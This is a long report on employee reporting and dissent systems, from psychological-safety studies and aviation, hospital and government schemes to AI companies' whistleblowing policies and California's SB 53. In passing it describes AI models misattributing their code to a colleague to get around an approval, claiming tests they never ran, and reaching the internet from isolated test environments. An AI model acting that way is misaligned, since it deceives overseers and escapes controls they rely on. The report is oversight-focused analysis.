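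Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that nurse managers in the stricter units tended to wear business suits, and that a nurse there who had made a mistake felt treated like a naughty two-year-old. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson stressed that these differences arose within the same hospital, in groups of about four to 20 people. An AI company that surveys its whole staff and reports one average could easily miss a team where nobody dares to mention a fault.

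With only eight units, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true value anywhere from just above zero to about 0.95, and even the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 might be due to chance. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones. The study shows that a higher count was poor evidence that the better-led units were more dangerous, but not that they were safer.

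### When a rising count is good news

Report counts can be misleading. In an invented example, one team encounters 40 faults in a model and reports 8 of them (20%), while another encounters 25 and reports 20 (80%). A manager who judged by the counts would worry about the second team, although it saw fewer faults and left only 5 unreported, compared with 32 for the first.

If a company makes reporting easier, the number of reports from a team should rise even if the model stays the same. A manager who has promised executives fewer incidents will not welcome the increase, and may discourage reports without meaning to. This is a good reason never to set a target for reducing the number of reports.

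The table shows how a company could interpret its count by also checking a random sample of sessions for mistakes, much as Anthropic checked uses of Claude Mythos 5.

| Employee reports per 1,000 sessions | Mistakes in a random sample | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Steady | Staff are noticing or reporting more |
| Rising | Rising | The model or the way people use it has got worse |
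| Falling | Steady | Staff are noticing or reporting less |
| Falling | Falling | The model has probably improved |

The third row is the dangerous one, because from the reports alone it looks just like the fourth. Sampling sessions may not reveal the difference, because whoever checks them may overlook the same things as the employees.

### From error reports to team learning

Edmondson's 1999 study tested the idea on more teams. At an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees, 427 members of 51 teams completed a survey measuring psychological safety and learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and trying new approaches. Two or three managers from outside each team who received its work also rated its learning and performance.

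Psychological safety correlated at 0.80 with the learning behaviour that team members reported and at 0.60 with the outside managers' ratings of that behaviour. Its correlation with the managers' ratings of performance was 0.47. Edmondson also found that a team's confidence in its own ability did not help predict learning once she controlled for psychological safety, so feeling able to fix a problem does not seem to make people admit that they have one.

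The drop from 0.80 to 0.60 is a reason to be cautious about the rest of this research. People who are happy with their team may give it high marks for everything, which makes any two of their answers look related. The share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 64% to 36% when someone else does the rating. The relationship is still strong, but a study that asked only the members would have exaggerated it considerably.

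### Voice and silence have partly different causes

Employees who often speak up about problems may still stay silent about others. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between how much people speak up and how much they hold back. An employee either raises a particular problem or doesn't, but someone can report small faults in a model every week and still keep quiet about the one that would delay a launch.

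Voice and silence also have different predictors. Sherf and colleagues drew on 162 papers to compare psychological safety with perceived impact, an employee's belief that speaking up can change something. Impact accounted for 67% of the predicted variation in voice, and safety for 28%. For silence, safety accounted for 85% and impact for 11%. The predicted variation is only part of the total variation between people. There is also less evidence on silence, with about 12,500 respondents compared with more than 50,000 for voice.

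The researchers then surveyed people repeatedly over six months and found the same pattern. Feelings about impact and safety predicted later voice and silence, but not the reverse. This makes it less likely that people decide to keep quiet and then justify it by calling the workplace unsafe. Another factor, such as a new manager, could still have changed both people's feelings and their behavior.

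*When is silence golden*, a larger analysis of 168 samples and 63,134 employees, reaches a similar conclusion. Psychological safety accounted for much of the predictable variation in silence, while factors such as autonomy, the freedom to decide how to do one's work, mattered more for voice. The two analyses probably share many studies, so they aren't independent confirmations.

Most findings about AI models are about problems, so they may not fit the average pattern for voice. Morrison's earlier review, also called *Employee Voice and Silence*, notes evidence that psychological safety is more closely tied to pointing out problems than to making suggestions. But Sherf and colleagues treat pointing out a problem as an attempt to achieve something, like any other kind of voice. If employees report problems for the same reasons they make suggestions, a company should begin by showing them what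 earlier reports changed. If reporting problems depends mainly on psychological safety, that will achieve little until employees believe that a report won't be held against them.

A company needs both to protect employees from punishment for reporting problems and to reply to their reports promptly, and it can look for signs of which is missing. If staff report plenty of trivial faults but nothing serious, they probably feel that serious reports are risky, and protection would help more. If they speak frankly in conversation but never use the reporting channel, they probably doubt that anyone reads it, and prompt replies would help more.

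### What happens when companies try to change it

Most of this research shows which employees speak up, but not what would get the others to speak up. Surveys can't answer that second question, because managers who run open teams may differ from other managers in many ways. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) report a randomised trial at the drug company Novartis and its Sandoz division. They ran it because they knew of no earlier causal evidence from a real workplace on what produces psychological safety.

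The trial involved about 1,000 teams and more than 7,000 employees in over 65 countries. The researchers divided the teams at random into three groups of similar size. Over six weeks in autumn 2021, managers in two groups received emails asking them to hold regular one-to-one meetings with each team member. One group also received a page of advice on asking about people's individual needs and hopes, and the other a page on removing obstacles to their work. The third group's managers heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

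Managers who received the advice about individual needs held roughly a quarter more one-to-one meetings. Psychological safety in their teams rose by 1.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100 where the average was already 83. That is 2.2%, or 0.16 of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call small. The effect of the advice about obstacles was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

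The effects varied with how much psychological safety a team had at the start. The advice about needs raised psychological safety by 4.4 points in the lowest third of teams and had no measurable effect in the top third. Advice about obstacles helped only the middle third, by 3 points. Castro and colleagues suggest that a manager has to establish some trust before conversations about obstacles are useful. If so, an AI company that wants to hear about faults should start with its most guarded teams and build some trust before asking them about faults.

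The trial found no clear change in whether employees felt free to speak their mind in the company as a whole, though the estimate is imprecise and a rise of up to about two points remains possible. Company-wide openness matters for informal testing because a finding about a model usually has to reach people outside the employee's own team. Someone who trusts their manager may still not trust the executives who decide on a launch.

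The main results cover only about half of the original teams, mostly because a team needed at least five answers both before and after the trial to be included. Teams that don't answer surveys may be the ones in which people feel least safe. The surveys also came soon after the six weeks ended, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety* puts the increase at 12%, but the 2.2% in the research paper is the safer figure because the paper shows the calculation. A 2025 version of the paper adds that the meetings worked particularly well for junior leaders and for mostly male teams.

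The trial measured how people felt, not whether they raised problems they would otherwise have kept quiet about. HCL's experiment with rewards counted employees' submissions, but only of ideas that managers had reason to welcome. In *Encouraging employees to submit ideas*, Klein (2025) registered a field experiment at a German company to test whether a more reassuring letter leads staff to submit more ideas. That experiment would not show whether reassurance makes staff more willing to report bad news.

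An AI company could run a better trial than any of these, because it keeps a record of what its employees saw. It could have the managers of randomly chosen teams answer every report within two days, leave the other teams as they are, and check a sample of sessions from both groups for mistakes that nobody reported. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of mistakes reported, it would need nearly 300 mistakes in each group. Anthropic's sample of 886 uses contained at most 57 clear mistakes, so the trial would require checking at least 9,000 sessions, and more if members of the same team behave alike. That is a lot for people to read, but Anthropic has already used Claude to search far larger collections of transcripts.

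## What can be learned from reporting systems in aviation, medicine and government?

For decades, airlines, hospitals and government agencies have asked their staff to report problems. Aviation has the best evidence on what makes people willing to report, and hospitals have the best measurements of how much goes unreported. The US nuclear regulator and the State Department also have formal procedures for employees who disagree with a decision.

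### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

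The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It failed because pilots and controllers did not trust an agency that could punish them. The FAA then asked NASA, which researches aviation safety but cannot discipline anyone, to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

Anyone can file a report with NASA. Pilots filed 69% of the 8,846 reports it received in February 2026, and flight attendants filed 15%. Most of the rest came from controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and the military. A report takes about half an hour to write. According to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the paperwork involved, about 85% of reports arrive through airlines, which forward what employees have already written for the airline's own safety scheme.

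Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. The analysts are mostly former or current pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA bars them from also working for the FAA or an airline. They delete names and other details that could identify the people involved. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says the agency later destroys the original report.

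The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections for people who file reports. The FAA promises not to seek the report or use it to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation another way, such as from a controller who saw it, it will not fine a violator who filed a report or suspend their licence, though it may still formally find that they broke the rules.

This waiver of penalties applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the person had no other violation in the previous five years, and they sent the report within ten days of the violation or of when they should have known about it. It does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes or accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached.

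When analysts spot a hazard, they send an anonymised alert to whoever could fix it, such as an airport or the FAA. NASA cannot order a fix. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law journal article, describes a pilot near Las Vegas whom controllers had cleared to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night. The pilot had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

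In the first quarter of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA sent 130 alerts and received replies to 108. Billings, a NASA researcher, reported that action was being taken on 70. By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Most reports lead to no alert, but NASA can still use them for research and training.

### Why report counts are not accident rates

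NASA received about 400 reports a month when its aviation safety reporting system began. In 2025 it received an average of 11,000 a month, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. The count depends on how much people fly, how many of them know about the system and how easily they can use it, so the increase doesn't show that flying became more dangerous. The count fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

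Several people may also report the same event, and each has a reason to, because the waiver covers only those who file. NASA combines reports of the same event in its database, but its *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not check whether the reports are true.

People may also switch to another channel. Air traffic controllers filed 44.5% of reports in the late 1970s but 3% in February 2026. They now have their own reporting programme, which probably explains much of the fall.

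In 2025 the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs its own reporting programme, received fewer reports and warned that staff might simply be taking part less. The Flight Safety Foundation recalls an FAA official joking that the way to reduce the rate of runway incidents is to stop reporting them. A high number of reports can even be a good sign, as in the hospital units that Edmondson studied.

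The reports are more useful for explaining mistakes than for counting them. Reynard, the system's director, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people admit to human error in more than 70% of reports, often in detail. Accident investigators rarely get such accounts, because the crew may be dead or worried about being sued.

Nobody has measured how many accidents the system has prevented, and Reynard thought nobody could. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, said the agency already knew about most of the problems in the reports. Bond was then trying to remove the waiver, so he was not neutral. But even the advisory committee, which strongly supported the system, conceded that it had not yet led to significant changes in aviation's organisations. NASA now says that the reports contributed to several later changes, including a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit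 during critical parts of a flight.

### How much harm hospitals record

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services has measured the share of problems that go unrecorded, which cannot be determined from aviation's figures. Reviewers first identified patients who had been harmed, then checked whether the hospitals had recorded the harm.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* covered patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who were discharged in October 2008. The hospitals' reporting systems captured only about 14% of the harmful events. Staff did not think they needed to report another 61%, and the remaining 25% were events they commonly reported but had not reported this time. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, staff had not voluntarily reported any of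 the "never events", errors so serious that they should never happen.

These results suggest that confusion about what to report mattered more than fear. But the explanations came from hospital administrators, and a nurse who kept quiet out of fear was unlikely to tell them so.

*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the HHS inspector general's most recent review (2025), covered patients who left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals captured 35% of 266 harmful events and missed 49%, while reviewers could not tell for the other 16%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, and in another 18% recording it was not standard practice. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm.

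The fall in missed events, from 86% to 49%, is hard to interpret because the first review looked at incident reports and the second included other ways of detecting harm, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In the second, reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Hospitals may have become much better at searching for harm without their staff becoming any more likely to report it, although TechTarget treats the fall as an improvement in reporting.

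Captured events often led to no investigation or improvement. The reviewers had enough information to tell what happened after 48 of them. Hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. If the other captured events had similar outcomes, only about 8% of the 266 events led to an improvement.

Both reviews recommended clearer definitions of what staff should record. An AI company could do this easily by giving its employees a page of real examples, including minor ones such as a model claiming to have run a test it never ran. The company should also tell employees that the list is incomplete, or they may ignore anything that isn't on it. ASRS avoids this problem by accepting reports of anything someone thinks might be unsafe.

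### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

An employee who thinks a decision is wrong needs an answer from someone who can change it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) provides for this by letting employees and contractors file a "differing professional opinion". The NRC (2015) defines this as a "conscientious expression" of a judgement that differs from an established staff view, a management decision or a policy. If a document is still in draft, employees can instead use a procedure called non-concurrence. According to an NRC chart, they did so no more than about 25 times a year between 2007 and 2019.

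After someone files a differing opinion, a panel of at least three people examines it. The filer may nominate only one member, according to *NRC’s Decision Making*, an article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the agency. The panel reports to a senior manager, who makes the decision, and the filer can appeal. The manager belongs to the organisation whose position is in dispute, so the process is less independent than ASRS.

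The process can be slow. In one case about how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue, documents the NRC lists show that the deciding manager received the differing opinion in October 2008 and appointed a panel in November. The panel reported in March 2009, the manager decided in May, and an appeal followed by July. In a 2017 case, the manager decided 23 days after the panel reported, and the agency published the opinions, the panel's report and the decision about three weeks later. The NRC (2023) has since added a faster route called rapid resolution.

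Reviewers have repeatedly worried about whether staff trust the process. In 2001 the agency set up a panel, mostly of senior managers but with a union representative, to examine how well it worked. The panel's recommendations included adding an appeal, appointing a programme manager, recognising people who file, and taking steps to reduce fear of retaliation (NRC, 2002). In a later review, the NRC collected staff concerns about both procedures and drafted recommendations for the most common ones.

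These recommendations suggest that employees were afraid to use the process, but they don't show how often anyone punished them for using it. A manager's decision can also be well reasoned and still be wrong, so measuring how well the process catches mistakes would require comparing many decisions with what later happened at the reactors.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could object internally to policies they had to support in public. Its best-known recent use was a memo against President Trump's January 2017 order barring refugees and travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries (Defense One, 2017). About 900 officials signed it, according to a Reuters report in Fortune (2017). The Washington Diplomat says the previous record was 51 signatures, on a 2016 memo about Syria.

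The memo leaked before the officials submitted it. White House spokesman Sean Spicer said they should "get with the program or they can go". The Associated Press (2017) reports that he also questioned whether people who had a problem with the president's agenda should continue in their jobs. DW's *Hundreds of US State Department officials sign dissent memo* points out that the law was supposed to protect the signatories from retaliation. The Nation's *The History of the State Department’s Dissent Channel* notes that the White House had removed several senior State Department officials only days earlier. A remark like Spicer's can deter people from dissenting even if no one is dismissed, especially so soon after those removals.

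The memo does not appear to have changed the policy. A federal court suspended the travel ban soon afterwards, in a separate process. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the channel's messages have changed a decision. The channel may sometimes have influenced officials privately, but its long history and the number of signatures are not evidence that it works.

The leak also made it harder for the White House to accept the memo's objections. A manager can accept a private objection without embarrassment, but the White House would have looked weak if it had publicly given way to 900 of its own officials. Without the leak, though, the public might never have known that so many officials objected.

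### Which features have evidence behind them?

Admirers of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) usually credit the neutral body that receives reports, the protection from punishment, the short form, the replies to reporters and the fixes that can be traced to reports. Only the neutral recipient and the protection have much comparative evidence behind them, and that evidence comes from American aviation, where the two changed at different times.

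| Scheme | Recipient | Protection from penalties | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports, from 1968 | FAA | Yes, for about a year | People sent reports |
| The same scheme, until 1971 | FAA | Withdrawn | Reports fell sharply and the FAA abandoned it |
| First safety programme, 1975–76 | FAA | Limited waiver | Few reports |
| ASRS, 1976–79 | NASA | Waiver for everyone involved | About ten times as many reports |
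| ASRS, since July 1979 | NASA | Waiver only for the person who files | Now usually over 10,000 reports a month |

The move from the FAA to NASA is the best evidence that reports should go to a body that cannot punish the people who file them, because the FAA had already offered to waive penalties in 1975. But the main pilots' and controllers' organisations, which had opposed the FAA's programme, encouraged their members to use NASA's, and their support may have mattered as much as the change of recipient.

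The collapse of the near-miss scheme suggests that protection matters. Eisenbraun's account relies on testimony at a 1979 congressional hearing from people who had a reason to emphasise the collapse, because they wanted to keep the ASRS waiver. The FAA's experience in 1975 also shows that protection is not enough if people distrust whoever offers it. Many in aviation believed that the agency had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near misses. If a company mishandles one round of reports, employees may ignore its next scheme, even if the rules are much better.

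Protection for people who file reports does not have to be complete. Bond complained that the original waiver had prevented 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324, and that one airline had told its pilots to file whenever they might have broken a rule. The FAA settled for a narrower waiver, and the system survived. The number of reports has grown since, but airlines now forward most of them, so the growth does not prove that narrowing the waiver did no harm. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says about 42% of reports don't involve broken rules, so many people file even when they don't need the waiver.

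There is less evidence for the other features. The forwarding arrangement with airlines saves people from writing the same report twice, but NASA has not published a comparison showing how many more reports this brings in. Reynard believed that people would stop reporting if they saw no results. In Reynard's time, NASA sent each reporter a thank-you letter, new blank forms and the latest safety newsletter, and encouraged analysts to add a personal note. These practices are sensible and inexpensive, and they fit Sherf and colleagues' finding that people speak up more when they think it will change something. But nobody seems to have tested whether a personal note made reporters more likely to report again.

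The effect of visible fixes on reporting is even harder to evaluate. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X marking an area that pilots might mistake for a taxiway. A pilot who sees the new marking may be more willing to report the next hazard, but may already have been keen to report. An AI company could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of its reporters what changed and comparing how often the two groups report over the next few months.

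### What would work at an AI company?

Aviation reports can stay anonymous partly because many people could have written them. A pilot who reports a confusing runway sign is one of many who have used that airport, but an employee who reports an unreleased model's behaviour may be one of very few who could have seen it. Suppose a company has 1,500 employees, one in ten can use the model, one in five of those uses a particular tool, and half of those used it on the day in question. Only 15 people could have written the report, and if it mentions that the model was reviewing a contract at the time, that may narrow the group to one.

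Session records make anonymous reporting harder because they usually show who was using the model. Some AI companies have anonymous hotlines, but these don't protect employees whose names appear in the evidence they submit. Removing the details that identify the employee may also remove what an engineer needs to find the fault. Aviation made a similar trade-off in 1976, when industry groups agreed to support ASRS after the FAA accepted that the database would not name airlines or the make and model of aircraft.

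A company could let one small group see the original session and rerun the task from a neutral account, so that the engineers see only the rerun. This would work for many findings about a model, but not for a concern about a manager, because the evidence may be a conversation between two people. The employee then needs protection from retaliation more than anonymity.

The group that receives reports should have no say over promotions or release dates. It would still be less independent than NASA, because the company's executives would pay its members. A company could send reports to an outside organisation instead, but they might reveal details of an unreleased model, so the organisation would need good security and a contract that protects trade secrets. The contract would also have to let the organisation share reports with someone other than the manager responsible for the model, or the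 company could use secrecy to bury them.

A limited waiver would be easier to copy. Some employees will hesitate to report a failure they contributed to, perhaps by approving a command without reading it. The company could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake that they report within ten days. Like the FAA, it would have to keep this promise even if it also learned about the mistake from another source, such as its monitoring software.

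Aviation also shows that a report can be useful before anyone has confirmed it. NASA does not investigate the reports it receives, but it can alert whoever is able to check them. An AI company should keep reports of behaviour that it cannot reproduce, and search them when a similar one arrives. The Las Vegas procedure changed after two reports, and independent reports of the same strange behaviour from two employees may be more informative than twenty failed attempts to reproduce it. The company would also have to record the failed attempts, so that people don't mistake an unconfirmed report for an established fault.

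AI companies have no shared body to collect their reports, as NASA does for aviation, so a warning at one company may never reach another. Airlines had the same problem before the TWA crash. If OpenAI had sent out an anonymised alert in May 2026, when its staff saw agents getting onto the internet, Anthropic might have searched its own evaluation runs almost two months earlier than it did. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise that what staff had seen mattered.

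An alert of this kind could be limited to the fact that a model had reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, and a list of settings to check. Rivals might guess which company the alert came from, since few companies build the most capable models. But they would learn little about how the model worked, and they could check their own systems the same day.

Persuading competing companies to agree on who should receive reports about AI models, and to let that organisation warn their rivals, would probably be harder than funding the system. NASA pays about $3 million a year to process ASRS reports, or roughly $24 for each of the 126,000 it expected in 2025. Each report about an AI model would cost more to analyse, since someone might have to read hours of the model's work, but there would be far fewer reports.

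Formal dissent would need to be much faster than it usually is at the NRC. A process that takes seven months is no use to an employee who objects to a launch next week. The non-concurrence procedure is a better model, because it applies before a decision is final. An employee could attach an objection to the draft release decision, and a panel of three, including one person the employee chose, could answer it in writing within two days. If the panel needed longer, the executive approving the launch would have to wait or record why the company was going ahead without an answer.

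## Which reporting and dissent channels do AI companies offer?

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compares nine leading AI companies using evidence collected up to 3 June. It found that only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a dedicated policy on how staff can report safety problems, and that neither policy lets an employee appeal the outcome.

In a hypothetical case, an unreleased model updates a shared script for an accountant and submits the change under the accountant's name, as Claude Mythos 5 once tried to do with a colleague's name. The accountant's manager then leaves the incident out of the launch summary for executives. The mislabelled code and the omission would often be reported through different channels, because the first is a finding about the model and the second is a concern about the manager's conduct.

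### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the accountant would probably start with the thumbs-down button or Slack. For safety matters that need more attention, Anthropic lists three other channels: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk.

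The forum is the best place to report the mislabelled code, because nobody was using the model to do harm, and a model misbehaving doesn't by itself mean Anthropic broke a commitment. But in its public description of the forum, Anthropic doesn't name anyone who has to read or answer posts.

Only the anonymous channel has published rules, which Anthropic released in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who raise concerns, describes them in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they are about that officer. Research partners and outside testing organisations also seem able to use the channel.

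The officer in charge of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy receives complaints that the company has broken it. That person knows the policy well but may also have made the decision that the complaint is about. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 5 out of 10 for having an impartial recipient and 0 for having a separate route for reports about senior executives.

The accountant could use this channel to report the manager only if the omission broke the RSP. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and shares them with its board. The accountant would have a reasonable case if the manager kept the finding out of one of those reports, but a much weaker one if the manager had only shortened an ordinary launch summary. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic has not published. These may be broader, because Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in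 late 2025 that its protection covered credible safety concerns even when no particular policy had been broken.

Anthropic updated the reporting policy in February 2026, but it still applies only to breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The updated version covers what a report should contain, how the company investigates, confidentiality and retaliation. The Future of Life Institute gave the reporting policy no marks for deadlines to acknowledge a report or tell the reporter the outcome.

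What counts as a breach has changed more than the reporting rules. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July. The first, version 3.0, weakened Anthropic's commitment to pause development, so a decision that would have breached the policy in January might have complied with it in March. An employee who wants to report a breach has to know which version applied at the time of the decision.

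AIWI praised Anthropic as the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system. As part of a review with METR, Anthropic informally shared some information about how much its staff use the system, but it does not publish regular figures.

### OpenAI

On 12 January, OpenAI replaced a three-page policy with a 13-page one that has a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns" (OpenAI, 2026). The mislabelled code belongs in this category. OpenAI's examples include misleading outputs that could cause harm, weak safeguards against known risks, and gaps in alignment work or launch processes.

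OpenAI wants staff to raise concerns in ordinary discussions first, because judging them takes a lot of context. An employee whose concern isn't resolved that way, or who feels uncomfortable, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The hotline accepts anonymous reports, and Compliance can reply through it without learning the reporter's identity.

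Compliance then consults people who know the subject and determines whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It can conclude that both are true, or refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation".

This review examines how OpenAI made a decision more than whether the decision was right. If the executives had seen the mislabelled code and chosen to launch anyway, Compliance could close the matter without anyone reconsidering the risk. The review would be more useful in the accountant's case, because the executives never saw the finding, and Compliance is supposed to look for such gaps.

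OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but only under its misconduct procedure. Someone who raises a safety concern anonymously through the Integrity Line can expect Compliance to follow up and to say when the review has ended, but OpenAI sets no deadline for either, so a launch could easily come first.

Misconduct includes intentional violations of OpenAI's policies on AI safety. If the accountant accused the manager of deliberately breaking such a policy, investigators would gather documents and interview people, and the deadlines would apply. An employee who wants a quick response therefore has a reason to allege misconduct instead of just reporting a finding. This is unfortunate, since the manager may only have misjudged what mattered. OpenAI could remove the incentive by applying the same deadlines to safety concerns.

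AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier three-page version, and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight, including three of the five it considered critical. It counted the separate safety category, the larger role for Compliance and the new deadlines as improvements, but did not mention that the deadlines are for misconduct. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when AIWI's comments arrived, so they may not have caused the changes.

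Compliance's larger role matters because OpenAI's reporting channels used to run through its legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in December 2025 that the same lawyers would have to defend the company against any complaint. AIWI still could not tell how independent Compliance is of the lawyers, HR and the executives.

AIWI listed other gaps in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI does not say whether an employee could enforce its promises in court, and it offers no appeal. Only the appendix for the European Union requires the reporter's consent before OpenAI reveals their identity. The policy contains no plan to measure whether the reporting system works. AIWI noted that OpenAI might do some of these things without writing them down, but an employee deciding whether to report can rely only on what is written.

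### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies had published a dedicated whistleblowing policy by June 2026. AIWI had asked AI companies to do so the previous year, and The Information reports that one of them, which it does not name, replied with a cease-and-desist letter.

Google's public code of conduct names people staff can approach and forbids retaliation. Google DeepMind described its internal policies to the Future of Life Institute in late 2025. As described, they are generous. They cover credible safety concerns even when no rule has been broken, so the mislabelled code would probably qualify. The company said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the reporter may go to leadership or a regulator. Outsiders cannot check this description against the policies.

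Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that only the people it covers can read. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it was writing another procedure for AI risks, which would allow anonymous reporting. This procedure would cover breaches of Meta's framework for advanced AI and "specific and substantial" dangers from catastrophic risk. Reports would ultimately go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A problem found by an ordinary employee, such as an accountant, might not be serious enough to qualify, and at least one of the people reading the report could have a strong interest in launching the system.

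xAI has said that its employees can take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. In late 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that its internal policy covered violations of laws and regulations, and selected none of the broader categories. It had no deadlines, and it specified no technical measures to protect the identity of anonymous reporters. The accountant's best option there would be an ordinary conversation with someone more senior than the manager.

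| Company | Mislabelled code | Manager's omission | Promised reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Everyday feedback or safety forum | Anonymous channel, if the omission broke the RSP | No deadline |
| OpenAI | Discussion, then Compliance or the Integrity Line | Misconduct procedure, if the manager intentionally broke a policy | Misconduct: 2 business days, then an update within 30 days. Safety concern: no deadline |
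| Google DeepMind | Unpublished internal policies | Unpublished internal policies | 7, 30 and 90 days, according to the company |
| Meta | Planned procedure, if the danger is catastrophic | Planned procedure, if the omission broke Meta's framework | Not public |
| xAI | No clear route | Internal policy, if the omission was illegal | No deadline |

### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that in January OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both criteria, but Anthropic has also written a framework for complying with the law.

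Under the law, as published on FindLaw, an employee at one of these companies may use the channel if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent notice in the workplace or in writing once a year.

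These intervals are too long for a launch, though the law allows companies to move faster. If the accountant reported the code a week before release, the first update could arrive three weeks after the release, and the directors might not read the report for three months.

AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly promise monthly updates, quarterly reports, a yearly notice or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI might still do all of this in practice, so the omissions don't prove that it was breaking the law.

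The larger problem for informal testers is that the law guarantees the channel only to a "covered employee". This is someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", in the definition on FindLaw. Such incidents include:

- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes injury or loss of property
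- a model using deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

The Institute for Law & AI says the definition could be read broadly, to cover everyone who works on information security, since they protect the model weights. It could also be read narrowly, to cover perhaps only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks it probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety, while Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls it "quite narrow". A court may have to decide, but either reading excludes accountants. Both also exclude contractors, who are not employees, although AI companies often use them to test models.

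The behaviour the accountant saw may also not qualify as a catastrophic risk. A model that puts a person's name on its own code to avoid a second approval has arguably used deception to get around a control. But a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An accountant cannot judge whether one mislabelled script makes such an event materially more likely.

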